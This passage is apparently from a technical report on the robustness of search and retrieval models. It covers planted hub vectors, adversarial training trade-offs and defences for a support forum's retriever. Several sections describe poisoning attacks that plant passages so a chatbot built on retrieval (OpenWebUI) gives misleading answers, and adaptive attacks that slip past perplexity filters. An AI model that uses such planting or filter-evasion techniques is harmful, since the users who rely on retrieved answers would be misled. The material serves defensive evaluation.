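Even without an attacker, some items appear in the results for far too many queries. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) credits Radovanović and colleagues with first defining these "hubs", points in a high-dimensional space that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points.

Researchers find hubs by counting how often each item appears in the top K results across queries and measuring how uneven the counts are. *HypRAG* (2026) did this with 6,980 queries and 100,000 MS MARCO passages. In one model, which represented each text by the vector of a single special token, 97.45% of the passages did not appear in any query's top ten. At least 30% would be missing with any model, because the top-ten lists have only 69,800 places in total. The remaining 2,550 passages appeared about 27 times on average.

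A vector planted near the queries' centroid is an artificial hub, and it can come first for far more queries than a natural hub does. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, searched 5,000 photographs with 25,000 captions. They changed each colour value in an ordinary photograph by at most 16 steps out of 255 to move its embedding towards the centroid of just 100 captions. With the ImageBind model, the altered photograph came first for 21,136 captions on average, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

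The table shows the results for all four models, in percent.

| Model | Clean recall@1 | Recall@1 with the hub planted | Captions with the hub first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 48.5 | 11.3 | 84.4 |
| ImageBind | 48.4 | 10.9 | 85.1 |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 28.3 | 1.4 | 97.6 |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8 | 8.8 | 62.0 |

Clean accuracy does not predict robustness here. The least accurate model was the most robust to the planted hub image, while the second least accurate was the least robust. ImageBind's recall@10 fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because the hub takes up one of the ten retrieved results.

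Zhang and colleagues found that the average cosine between two captions in ImageBind was 0.219, so the best planted vector should have an average score of about √0.219 ≈ 0.47 under the derivation. They measured 0.454 for the centroid. The altered photograph reached 0.392, higher than the 0.311 that captions averaged with their correct photographs.

Those correct photographs score so low because ImageBind embeds pictures and texts in separate regions. The average cosine between a random photograph and a random caption is 0.014. The captions share a direction that genuine photographs mostly lack, so the hub can easily outscore them. Arctic may similarly embed queries and passages in separate regions.

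Searching for images with other images removes this advantage. In a search of 200 bird photographs, ImageBind ranked the hub first for only 5.5% of queries, because the genuine photographs also scored high, though the hub still reached the top ten for 87.7%. The centroid derivation alone would predict a more successful hub, since the average cosine between two images was 0.292, higher than between two captions.

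Natural hubs do little harm to clean scores. Zhang and colleagues tried a correction that lowers the scores of images that match many sample queries, and it raised ImageBind's clean recall@1 only from 48.4% to 49.9%. With the correction, the planted hub never ranked first, but a hub aimed at a narrow cluster of captions still ranked first for 95.3% of the captions in that cluster.

Hubs in text retrieval are harder to confine to one subject. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) optimised planted vectors to match one topic while penalising matches elsewhere. With no penalty, the vectors reached the top ten for 93% of queries on the topic and 21% of all queries. A moderate penalty reduced these figures to 59% and 6.6%, and a strong one reduced them to 7% and almost zero. The paper attributes this trade-off to anisotropy, since moving a vector towards one topic also moves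 it towards the others if all topics lie in roughly the same direction. The exception was a small, isolated set of COVID queries, where a hub could be effective on its topic and almost never be retrieved for other queries.

They also tried to detect hubs by counting how many of 5,571 sample queries would return a document in the top ten. A threshold that flagged about 1% of ordinary documents caught the planted vectors but also flagged 86% of the natural hubs. They conclude that this count can't be used to distinguish planted vectors from natural hubs. Judging by their figures, a higher threshold could separate the stronger attacks, since 99% of natural hubs were in the top ten for no more than 0.3% of the sample queries.

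Detection was weakest on E5-large, the most crowded of the five encoders tested, where it caught 58% of the vectors aimed at one topic. It caught all such vectors on the other four encoders. One of those, GTE-large, is almost as crowded as E5-large, so crowding can't fully explain the weaker detection.

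## What training for robustness costs

The support forum's engineers could keep an accurate retriever and train it to resist attacks. Experiments that train one kind of model in several ways provide the best evidence of how much performance on clean data they would lose.

### Adversarial training for a ranker

Adversarial training generates attacks on a model as it learns and trains the model on them. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied this to models that rerank web passages found by keyword search. The attack replaces up to 20 words in a passage with synonyms to raise the passage's rank.

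For each of 100,000 training queries, they took ten passages that were not the correct answer and attacked each one, keeping the version whose score rose most. They then trained the model to reduce

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{nat}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{adv}}$$

*L*_nat is the usual contrastive loss on clean passages, and *L*_adv measures how much the attack changes the ranking. The weight λ, set to 0.5, balances the two.

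Suppose a model gives three forum posts scores of 2, 1 and 0, where the first is the right answer and the last is the repair seller's. Converting the scores to shares, as InfoNCE does, gives 67%, 24% and 9%, so *L*_nat is −ln 0.67 ≈ 0.41. The seller then swaps in synonyms that raise the last score to 1.5, and the shares become 51%, 19% and 31%. One version of *L*_adv, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of shares are, and here it equals 0.14. Averaging the two losses gives a total of 0.27. Training can reduce this total by raising the right answer's score or by making the seller's score less sensitive to synonyms.

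*L*_adv compares the model's output only with its earlier output, so it needs no labels. It is meant to reduce boundary error, the mistakes that appear only under attack. Two other versions that compare the order of the whole list instead of the shares worked slightly better.

The next table shows results for a reranker based on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks. A query scores 1 if the first correct passage ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second, and 0 if it is outside the top ten. The last column gives the share of attacked passages that rose in the ranking at all.

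| Training | Clean | Attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92% |
| With random synonyms | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63% |
| Plain adversarial | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55% |
| Adversarial, comparing whole lists | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36% |

Plain adversarial training, which adds the attacked passages to the training data, lost about one point of clean performance and gained about two under attack. The method that compares lists improved both. Two other networks showed the same pattern, so the loss in clean performance came from the training method. But the list-comparing method also learned from unlabeled passages, which may account for some of its clean gain.

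A fourth defence, which guarantees that the top of the ranking stays stable under this attack, scored 0.320 on clean queries and 0.303 under attack. The attack barely changed its score, but the undefended model scored higher both with and without the attack.

The new loss moved the Pareto frontier outwards, but designers still have to trade clean performance against robustness. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, raising λ too far reduced robustness considerably and hardly improved clean performance. Lowering it too far had the opposite effect.

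### Larger models and more data

In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger model or more data could make up for any loss. They used BERT retrievers and a similar Chinese family, ERNIE. The models had 0.5 to 87 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, and learned from 30,000 to 480,000 matching pairs of queries and passages.

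They measured performance by contrastive entropy, which is the InfoNCE loss for one correct passage and 256 random ones. Lower is better, and a model that gave all 257 passages the same score would have a loss of ln 257 ≈ 5.5. To measure robustness, they computed this loss on unfamiliar subjects and on lists in which they had applied the synonym attack to nine passages.

The results for model size fit a power law:

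$$L(f)=\left(\frac{M}{f}\right)^{\mu}+\delta$$

Here *f* is the number of parameters, *M* is a fitted constant, and δ is the loss that would remain at any model size. The exponent μ determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as the model grows. When μ is 0.55, making the model ten times as large removes 72% of the loss above δ. The law for training data has the same form, with its own exponent. The table gives the clean exponent first, then the robust one.

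| Robustness test | Exponents for model size | Exponents for data |
|---|---|---|
| English, unfamiliar subjects | 0.55, 0.55 | 1.11, 0.83 |
| Chinese, unfamiliar subjects | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.52, 0.51 |
| English, attacked, after adversarial training | 0.87, 1.14 | 0.87, 0.80 |

The table has no row for attacks on ordinarily trained models because those results were too noisy to fit a curve. Robustness generally improved with model size and data but fluctuated, while clean performance followed a smooth curve. Clean performance is therefore an imprecise guide to robustness, even among models of one family with the same training. After adversarial training, robustness also followed a curve, with a closer fit for data (R² = 0.995) than for model size (R² = 0.908).

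The exponents don't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that clean performance gains more from model size and robustness gains more from data. On English, model size helped clean performance and robustness to unfamiliar subjects equally, and after adversarial training the size exponent was larger for robustness. None of the data exponents was larger for robustness than for clean performance.

In the English curves, going from 30,000 to 480,000 pairs lowers the loss by a total of 0.18 on unfamiliar subjects and 0.09 on clean data. After adversarial training, the same increase lowers the loss by 0.13 on attacked lists and 0.15 on clean data. More data clearly helped with unfamiliar subjects, but there is little sign that it helps more against attackers than on clean queries.

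### Four ways to train the same retriever

Liu and colleagues also compared four training strategies using the same model and amount of data. Standard training uses random wrong passages. Hard-negative training adds wrong passages that keyword search ranks highly, denoising training adds noisy documents, and adversarial training uses their 2023 method.

Adversarial training gave the best robustness but poor clean performance. Denoising training was more robust than hard-negative training but less accurate on clean data. Standard training was the least robust of the four, and hard-negative training beat it on both robustness and clean performance.

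So standard training was inside the Pareto frontier. A developer who switched from it to hard negatives would improve both robustness and clean performance. It isn't clear how much of the robustness gain would hold against attacks, because the robustness score here averages results on attacked lists and on unfamiliar subjects. Hard negatives might have helped only on unfamiliar subjects.

Adversarial training performed poorly on clean data in the 2025 comparison, which is surprising because the same method had improved clean rankings in 2023. One likely reason is that the attacked examples replaced a quarter or half of the ordinary training data, to keep the total constant.

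Clean loss may also exaggerate how much adversarial training harms performance on clean data. For the largest English models, the fitted clean loss is about 0.06 after standard training and 0.3 to 0.4 after adversarial training, which means the correct passage's typical share of the probability falls from about 94% to around 70%. But training a model to give steadier scores may also push those scores closer together, which raises the loss even if the ranking of passages stays the same. Recall or nDCG would have shown whether the ranking got worse.

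### Adjusting the balance during training

The frontier suggests that a fixed balance between clean and attacked examples may be wasteful. Pareto training adjusts the balance at every step. It minimises

$$L=\omega\,\ell_R+(1-\omega)\,\ell_E$$

where ℓ_R is the loss on robustness data and ℓ_E the loss on clean data. After each step, it changes the weight ω:

$$\omega_{t+1}=\omega_t-0.1\left(\frac{\ell_E}{\ell_R}-\frac{1}{\omega_0}\right)$$

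Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1. The starting weight ω₀ is the ratio of robustness to clean performance at the estimated frontier. If ω₀ is 0.5, the rule steers the clean loss towards twice the robust loss. If the clean loss is instead three times the robust loss, the weight on robustness falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and training concentrates more on clean data. To estimate the frontier and find ω₀, the developer first has to train models with several other strategies.

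In the experiments, Pareto training came close to the frontier. Liu and colleagues also report that, on a budget of $5,000, it made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as it was with standard training. This figure is a prediction for models with 1,000 to 10,000 parameters, but the smallest model they trained had 500,000.

The models are this small because the cost formula sets the cost of running a model at $0.43 per parameter. At that price, the 87-million-parameter model would cost $37 million to run, which looks like an error in units. The predicted clean losses are also plotted on a scale from 10 to 100,000, although a model that couldn't tell any passages apart would have a loss of 5.5. The 2.5-fold gain is therefore not a useful guide for a real retriever.

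The fitted formulas are more informative at the model and dataset sizes used in training. For 87 million parameters and 480,000 pairs, they give a robust loss of 0.36 after standard training and 0.15 after Pareto training, with the clean loss rising from 0.095 to 0.104. That would be a good trade-off, but the formula for standard training was fitted partly to attack results that were too noisy to fit on their own.

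### The 175-billion-parameter estimate

Liu and colleagues estimate that improving Llama2Vec, a retriever with 7 billion parameters, by 10% in both robustness and clean performance would take ten times the training data and a model "comparable to GPT-4 (175B)". Llama2Vec is already 80 times as large as the largest model they trained, and a model with 175 billion parameters would be about 2,000 times as large.

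The figure of 175 billion parameters is also the size of a different model, GPT-3, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose GPT-4's size. Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 announcement of ChatGPT for the figure.

Their own formulas don't give this estimate either, at least if a 10% improvement means a 10% lower loss and the starting model learned from 480,000 pairs. With ten times the data, about 16 billion parameters would be enough for both improvements. A model with 175 billion parameters would lower the robust loss by 28% and the clean loss by 18%.

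The smaller estimate isn't reliable either. About three quarters of the predicted clean loss at 7 billion parameters is the constant δ, which comes from fits to much smaller models. Liu and colleagues list their use of only BERT-sized models as a limitation.

Experiments with larger models give little reason to expect robustness to rise steadily with size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked text classifiers with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters by adding a few carefully chosen tokens to each input. On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

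These are classifiers, so the comparison with retrievers is indirect. But the retrievers that Li and colleagues tried to poison also varied widely at similar sizes.

### How the baseline changes the apparent cost

Image classifiers provide the largest collection of robust models. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, compares the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained classifiers with that of ordinary ones. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models score on average. The last column covers only the ten most robust models in each test, again compared with the best ordinary model.

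| Test | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind the median ordinary model | Behind the same architecture | Top ten, behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each colour value changed by up to 8/255 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total change limited | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

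On ImageNet, training for robustness appears to lower clean accuracy by 17.9 points when compared with the best ordinary model, and by 8.5 points when compared with ordinary models of the same architecture. The best ordinary model may be larger, newer or trained on far more images, so the 17.9-point gap includes the effect of any such differences. That gap is still useful for estimating how much accuracy a company would lose by installing a robust model instead of the best available one.

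The median depends on which models people happened to submit. Ordinary entries for ImageNet range from 38.1% to 91.0%, so a few more weak entries would make the drop in accuracy from robust training look smaller.

Comparing robust and ordinary models with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of training, but the comparison isn't exact. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra training data, which can hide part of the loss in clean accuracy. The ordinary ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe even where a better one exists, which can also hide part of the loss. One robust ImageNet model beat its matched baseline by 0.4 points.

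The same-architecture column includes only exact matches. *VanillaBench* also gives averages that use a related network where no exact match exists, which raises the CIFAR-100 gap to 17.5 points. At least part of that increase appears to come from a mistake. The most robust CIFAR-100 model scores 75.1% on clean images, and its stated gap of 20.2 points implies a baseline of 95.3%, which is the related network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset with only ten classes. Against the typical matched CIFAR-100 baseline of 80.75%, the model would be about six points behind.

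For a retriever, the most useful baseline would be the same network trained on the same data without attacks, because that comparison measures how much robustness training lowers accuracy on clean data. The designer should also compare the robust retriever with the best model the company could otherwise install, since users would notice that difference.

### Robustness can rise and then fall during fine-tuning

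A developer can also lose robustness without choosing to. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (ICCV 2025), a study of 231 models, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues took an image model already trained on 14 million pictures, adapted it to new classification tasks, and tested it repeatedly along the way. None of the training included a defence.

The study compared seven fine-tuning strategies. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, and linear probing updates only the final layer. The other five each train a set of parameters less than 4% the size of the model. For example, BitFit adjusts only the constants that each layer adds to its output, and Compacter inserts small trainable modules between layers.

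Five datasets tested robustness to pixel changes of up to 1/255, and a sixth tested robustness to unfamiliar image styles, such as sketches. On Caltech-256, which contains images of everyday objects, several of the strategies reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%.

Accuracy and robustness therefore rose together at first, but later one fell as the other rose. The sign of their correlation depends on whether one compares early or late versions of the model from the same training run.

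Robustness declined more steeply on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, it stayed fairly stable while the model gained its last two points of accuracy. When the model had to distinguish 200 bird species or many dog breeds, robustness dropped sharply over the last ten points. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest that fine distinctions force a model to rely on fragile details.

They compared the strategies by the area under each one's Pareto frontier, where a larger area means better trade-offs. They recommend BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones. The evidence for preferring Compacter on complex tasks is thin, because BitFit had the largest area on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and was within 0.01 of Compacter, the leader, on the other three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the area was 0.21 for BitFit, 0.11 for full fine-tuning and 0.06 for linear probing, so the choice of strategy can matter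 a great deal even without adversarial training.

Performance on unfamiliar styles levelled off instead of declining in this way, and it stayed close to ordinary accuracy. This is a reason to be wary of the combined robustness score in the retrieval study, because its two halves may respond differently to the same training.

An engineer who fine-tunes a retriever on forum posts could save several intermediate versions and attack each one. An earlier version may be a better choice than the one with the best clean score if it is nearly as accurate and much more robust. Nobody seems to have tested whether retrievers show the same peak, so it would be worth checking for one before relying on this approach.

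### When the cost comes from the task

If a new training method improves robustness without lowering clean performance, and the data, model size and attacker stay the same, then the old method was less robust than it had to be. Replacing standard training with hard negatives met this condition, at least on the combined robustness score. The reranker trained to keep whole lists stable nearly did. In image search, unsupervised fine-tuning of CLIP and anchored fine-tuning of place-recognition models also kept more clean performance than simpler methods did.

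Even if every known method of training for robustness lowers accuracy on clean data, a better method may exist. Proving that the task itself causes the loss takes an argument like Tsipras and colleagues' theorem.

Still, the loss in clean accuracy seems to depend on the task. In *VanillaBench*, models of the same architecture lost 7.9 points on average on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and 14.0 points on a hundred classes, with the same attack budget. The type of attack also matters, since models trained to resist the weaker attack on CIFAR-10 lost only 4.0 points. These averages cover different sets of models, so they are only suggestive, but the fine-tuning results for birds and dogs are consistent with them.

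For the forum, robustness to reworded posts will probably cost little unless right and wrong answers differ only in a "not".

### Attacks that the training left out

The best methods make models more robust with little loss of accuracy on clean data, but this finding applies to the attacks that their developers chose. Liu and colleagues trained and tested their rerankers against synonym replacement and left other attacks to future work, so their results don't show how such a model would handle a planted passage full of odd words.

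Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, trained a small retriever against readable falsehoods. A language model rewrote correct passages to add invented facts, reverse key statements or introduce faulty reasoning. For a query *q*, a correct passage *d*⁺ and its false version *d*⁻, the training loss was

$$L=\max\bigl(0,\;s(q,d^-)-s(q,d^+)+0.2\bigr)$$

If the correct passage scores 0.80 and the false one 0.75, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero once the correct passage scores 0.2 higher than the false one. Ordinary contrastive training rarely includes such pairs.

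With 10% of the material poisoned, the attack still succeeded on 7.2% of queries, even though the false passages came from the same three families as those used in training. Kumar and colleagues warn that the retriever may partly have memorised which passages were correct for its training queries. Those memorised passages would not help with a new fault code, because they would not show whether the customer needs a fuse or a whole machine. They also did not test attacks that use the model's gradient, such as GASLITE.

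Howe and colleagues found that after adversarial training, larger classifiers were often more robust than smaller ones to a type of attack not used in training. The larger classifiers also needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total.

The attacker can also use more computation. For every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, doubling the computation for both adversarial training and the attack made the attack succeed more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so the researchers think that defenders could eventually gain the advantage with much larger models.

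## Choosing and protecting a model in deployment

Robust training helps mainly against attacks like those used in training, so the support forum's engineers will have to choose among models that some attacker can fool. Whether they should give up clean performance for a better score under attack depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose attackers target a share *a* of queries, and a model scores *C* on clean queries and *P* on attacked ones. Its expected score is

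$$(1-a)\,C+a\,P$$

### The break-even share of attacks

The code-search study by Capozzi and colleagues provides figures to try this on. In the pool of 128 functions, Trex had a recall of 0.95 before the untargeted attack and 0.04 after it. The fuzzy hash Catalog1 had 0.69 and 0.60. Trex leads by 0.26 on clean queries and trails by 0.56 on attacked ones, so their expected recalls are equal when

$$0.26\,(1-a)=0.56\,a,\qquad a=\frac{0.26}{0.82}\approx 0.32$$

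Trex is the better choice if attackers target less than about 32% of queries, and Catalog1 if they target more.

This assumes that every miss does the same harm. Missing a function that somebody has disguised is usually worse, because that person probably means to exploit it. If a miss under attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even share is

$$a^*=\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta C+k\,\Delta P}$$

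where Δ*C* is the more accurate model's lead on clean queries and Δ*P* is the more robust model's lead on attacked ones. With *k* = 20, the break-even share for Trex and Catalog1 falls to about 2.3%, or one query in 44.

The table applies the formula to several pairs of models from earlier sections. The numbers after each name are its clean and post-attack scores.

| More accurate model | More robust model | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, *k* = 20 |
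|---|---|---|---|
| Trex (0.95, 0.04) | Catalog1 (0.69, 0.60) | 32% | 2.3% |
| Trex (0.95, 0.04) | Gemini (0.71, 0.07) | 89% | 29% |
| SAFE (0.94, 0.07) | jTrans (0.81, 0.34) | 33% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-14B reranker (0.75, 0.19) | Flan-T5-XL reranker (0.69, 0.70) | 11% | 0.6% |
| CLIP (0.447, 0.009) | CLIP, unsupervised robust fine-tuning (0.422, 0.334) | 7% | 0.4% |

(The SAFE and jTrans figures come from the attack with a small size penalty, and the CLIP figures from the Oxford landmarks.)

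Gemini ranks above Trex for robustness, but choosing it gives up 24 points of clean recall to gain three points under attack, which is worthwhile only if almost nine in ten queries are attacks. A slightly more robust learned model is rarely worth a large loss of accuracy. The jTrans row is different because jTrans kept a useful recall under the weaker attack. Robust fine-tuning of CLIP has the lowest break-even share because it reduced clean performance so little.

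### What the calculation leaves out

Catalog1's post-attack recall of 0.60 is the least reliable number in the first row, because the attack's rewrites probably barely change the byte sequences it compares. If an attacker who had studied Catalog1 could lower its recall to 0.17, the post-attack recall of the block-counting method GSIZE, the break-even share would rise from 32% to 67%. At a recall of 0.04 or below, Catalog1 would never be the better choice. The formula favours whichever model has faced the weakest attack, so a designer should compare models only after somebody has tried hard to break each one.

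The share of queries that attackers target also depends on the model. If they target 20% of queries whichever tool the analyst uses, the expected recall is 0.77 for Trex and 0.67 for Catalog1. But if Trex's known weakness attracts more attackers and they target 40% of its queries, its expected recall drops to 0.59. Past incidents are a poor guide to this share, because an analyst may never learn about a function that an attack kept out of the results.

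The break-even share also depends on how success is measured. One of the four correct answers in each pool is an unaltered copy of the query function, so an analyst might count a search as successful only if it finds at least two of the four. By this measure, Trex succeeds on 99% of clean queries and 4% of attacked ones, while Catalog1 succeeds on 85% and 63%. This lowers the break-even share from 32% to about 20%.

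Designers who can't estimate what share of inputs will be attacks could set a minimum standard instead. *Are We There Yet?*, by Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues, proposes a procedure for deciding whether dense retrieval should replace keyword search. The new system must improve significantly on at least one primary criterion. It can be rejected for a significant loss on any of the other criteria, called "guardrails". In their web-search example, dense retrieval passed an extensive set of guardrail tests, such as queries with rare words, but none included an attacker.

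Post-attack performance would work well as a guardrail. The forum could reject any new retriever that returns planted posts significantly more often than the current one. Hofstätter and colleagues also recommend testing subsets of queries separately, because an average can hide serious failures. The forum should test repair queries on their own, since the seller attacks only those.

### Firmware, web search and border control

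In firmware search, many vulnerable functions are probably there because a manufacturer used an old software library, not because somebody hid them. Attacks should make up a larger share of cases in malware analysis, where malware writers expect defenders to examine their code.

The best choice also depends on whether attackers can query the search tool. If they can, Trex and BinFinder both fail, with recalls of 0.04 and 0.06. If they have to build the attack on another model, BinFinder keeps an average recall of 0.77 and Trex only 0.38. BinFinder's clean recall is four points lower than Trex's, so against these transferred attacks it becomes the better choice once attackers target about 9% of queries. An analyst with a private search tool therefore has good reason to choose BinFinder, even though it was the easiest model to steer towards a chosen function when the attacker could see its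 scores.

A language model that retrieves pages from the public web faces planted documents instead. A planted page may take only one place in the results, so nDCG can stay high while the answer becomes wrong. The harm then needs its own term. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, E5 had a clean nDCG of 0.418 and all-MPNet had 0.397, but ten planted passages reached 70% of queries on their subject with E5 and 27% with all-MPNet. Suppose each query with a planted passage in its top ten does as much harm as losing *h* points of nDCG, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. All-MPNet is the better choice if

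$$0.43\,a\,h>0.021$$

With *h* = 1, this means attackers must target about 5% of queries. Repair questions could easily make up that much of a support forum, and a seller would need only ten planted posts to attack all those questions.

The harm also depends on what the language model does with the planted text. The chatbot in Ben-Tov and Sharif's Harry Potter test ran on OpenWebUI, a popular application that searches a user's documents with the MiniLM retriever by default. After the poisoning, seven of its 20 answers were negative, up from none. The attack worked even though the application split up the novels before indexing them, which often mixed the planted text with genuine text. MiniLM was one of the harder retrievers to poison in their main tests, so choosing a relatively robust model would not be enough to prevent this attack.

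At a border, a system may compare a traveller with their passport photograph or search for their face on a watch list. Someone using another person's passport wants to produce a match, while someone on a watch list wants to avoid one. Shapira and colleagues tested face models only against attacks meant to avoid a match. Their robust fine-tuning raised ResNet's accuracy on attacked LFW pairs by 13.5 points and changed its clean accuracy by at most one point. If clean accuracy fell by a full point and errors on clean and attacked pairs were equally harmful, the fine-tuning would break even when about 7% of comparisons were attacked.

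At a border, the 7% threshold applies only to people on the watch list, because they are the only people the system can miss. It seems plausible that more than 7% of them would try to avoid recognition, so the robust version looks like the better choice.

The exact figures would not carry over to a real border, though. Shapira and colleagues set each model to accept 1% of pairs showing different people, so comparing one traveller with a list of 1,000 faces would produce about ten false matches. A border system needs a much stricter threshold, which would change both the clean and the attacked scores. The attack also edits digital pictures, and a traveller can't normally edit what the border camera records, although they can change their face or hair and perhaps submit an altered photograph with an application.

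### Protecting a search against altered queries

Designers can also protect the system around the model, though many measures help against only one kind of attack.

An attacker who disguises a function wants to keep the correct answers out of the results. Running two search tools and showing both lists makes this harder, because the combined list contains at least as many correct answers as the better of the two. Transfer tests by Capozzi and colleagues suggest how much this could help. On functions altered to fool Trex, Trex had a recall of 0.04 and BinFinder had a recall of 0.80, so showing both lists would have raised recall to at least 0.80. On functions altered to fool BinFinder, Trex had a recall of 0.41.

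Capozzi and colleagues did not test a combined system, and an attacker who knew about both tools could optimise against both scores at once. The two most useful rewrites, which insert code into existing blocks or into branches that never run, change nearly all the features that the eight models use. Adding Catalog1 as a third tool would probably force the attacker to alter the original byte sequences as well. However, an analyst using all three tools would have to check up to three times as many results.

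Longer lists from a single model offer limited protection. In a pool of 512 functions, the attack pushed more than 80% of the correct versions out of ZEEK's top 100, and a random list of 100 would miss about as many. ZEEK was still one of the most robust models at that list length. Longer lists also make targeted attacks easier.

Limiting access to the scores should help more, at least against attacks that need them. For a function of 100 instructions, Capozzi and colleagues' attack needs about 3,000 queries in each round just to find the most influential instructions, plus more to test the rewrites. A limit of a few hundred queries per user would stop this version of the attack, unless the attacker had many accounts.

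The transfer results show what attackers can achieve without any access to the target.

| Attacker | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the target model's scores | 96% | 57% |
| Builds the attack on another model | 62% | 10% |
| Makes random changes | 50% | 8% |

Hiding the model's scores almost stops targeted attacks from working but does much less against untargeted ones. Even random changes pushed half of the correct versions out of the top ten.

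A website that hides its scores also gains little protection if attackers can use the same retriever elsewhere. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that seven of the ten best retrievers on a public leaderboard were openly available, and that MiniLM had been downloaded more than 300 million times by February 2025. Chang and colleagues didn't need a model's parameters, because they could buy its embeddings from OpenAI.

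Human reviewers can't recover a result that the search leaves out. They could help with targeted attacks, where a malicious function appears next to harmless ones and an analyst might notice that they do different things. Successful targeted attacks added an average of about 150 instructions to functions that started with about 100. But the added code only has to look plausible to a busy analyst at a quick glance, and Capozzi and colleagues did not test whether analysts would notice it.

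### Protecting a collection against planted documents

Combining search methods works differently when the attacker plants a document. If the forum shows the top results from a dense retriever and a keyword search side by side, the seller needs to fool only one of them. Merging the two rankings is safer because a post then ranks higher if it does well in both.

One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a document 1/(60 + rank) points for each list it appears in and adds them up. A planted post that ranks first in the dense list but does not appear in the keyword list scores 1/61 ≈ 0.016. A genuine post that ranks 20th in both lists scores 2/80 = 0.025. If ten genuine posts do that well, the planted one drops out of the top ten. The seller could respond by adding the words customers usually search for, which would raise the post's keyword rank. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked dense retrievers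 that weren't combined with keyword search, so their success rates don't show how much a merged ranking would help.

A second option is to filter out suspicious documents. GASLITE's passages end in odd strings of words, which usually have a high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them a low probability. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter that removed any passage whose perplexity was higher than that of every genuine passage, so it never rejected a genuine one. It blocked the standard attack on E5.

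Three adapted versions of the attack kept most of their success after filtering. One added perplexity to the quantity that the attack optimises, another shortened the added text to ten tokens, and the third used only tokens that GPT-2 ranked among the most likely 1%. A stricter filter would catch more planted passages, but rejecting 0.1% of genuine passages would remove about 8,800 from a collection of 8.8 million.

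The filter on vector length worked better. The adapted attack on Contriever-MS reached only 9.6% of queries instead of all of them. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect a better-tuned attack to do better, and they say both filters can be bypassed. Still, an attacker who succeeds about a tenth as often is a much smaller problem. The length filter is useful only for dot-product models.

The most direct protection is to control who can add documents. If the forum searched only official manuals and posts by staff, the seller couldn't plant anything without breaking into an account, but customers would lose useful answers from other customers. The forum could limit that loss by searching trusted documents first and open posts only when nothing relevant appears, but the seller could still target faults that the manuals don't cover.

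Limiting posts per account is a weaker defense, because a single passage reached the top ten for more than 65% of unseen queries on its subject in one of Ben-Tov and Sharif's demonstrations. Having many genuine documents may not help either. In another of their tests, ten planted advertisements for an invented phone appeared for about as many queries as the iPhone did, although about 115,000 passages in the collection mentioned the iPhone or related terms.

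Moderators would probably notice the odd endings GASLITE adds to posts if they read them. Checking every post takes a lot of work, so they could start with new posts that appear in the results for unusually many queries. A fluent post that wrongly recommends replacing a whole machine instead of a fuse would be harder to catch, because moderators would need to know the machine. Chatbot users are in a worse position than moderators because they may not see the planted text at all. In OpenWebUI, the interface showed users only the answer.

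### What an evaluation report should contain

The break-even formula requires clean and post-attack performance measured on the same queries. The next table lists what else a useful report would include, with an invented test for the support forum as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A seller who has the retriever's parameters and half of the repair queries, and wants a post in the top ten for the other half |
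| Attack budget | Ten posts of up to 150 words, and the same number of search steps against every model |
| Clean performance | nDCG@10 and recall@10, for all queries and for repair queries separately |
| Post-attack performance | The same measures on the same queries, and the share with a planted post in the top ten |
| Control | The same results for ten ordinary advertisements that nobody has optimised |
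| Adaptive attack | A version designed to pass the forum's filters and rank well in its keyword search |
| Models | The current retriever and every candidate |
| Uncertainty | The number of test queries and a range for each success rate |

The control separates the effect of the attack from the effect of ordinary text. In code search, for example, an untargeted transfer rate of 62% looks less impressive because random changes achieved 50%.

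Testing several models matters because one model's attack success rate is hard to interpret on its own. If planted posts appear in the results for 20% of repair queries, the engineers need to know whether the figure for other models would be closer to 5% or 60%. With only 200 test queries, a model at 25% would not be clearly worse than one at 20%.

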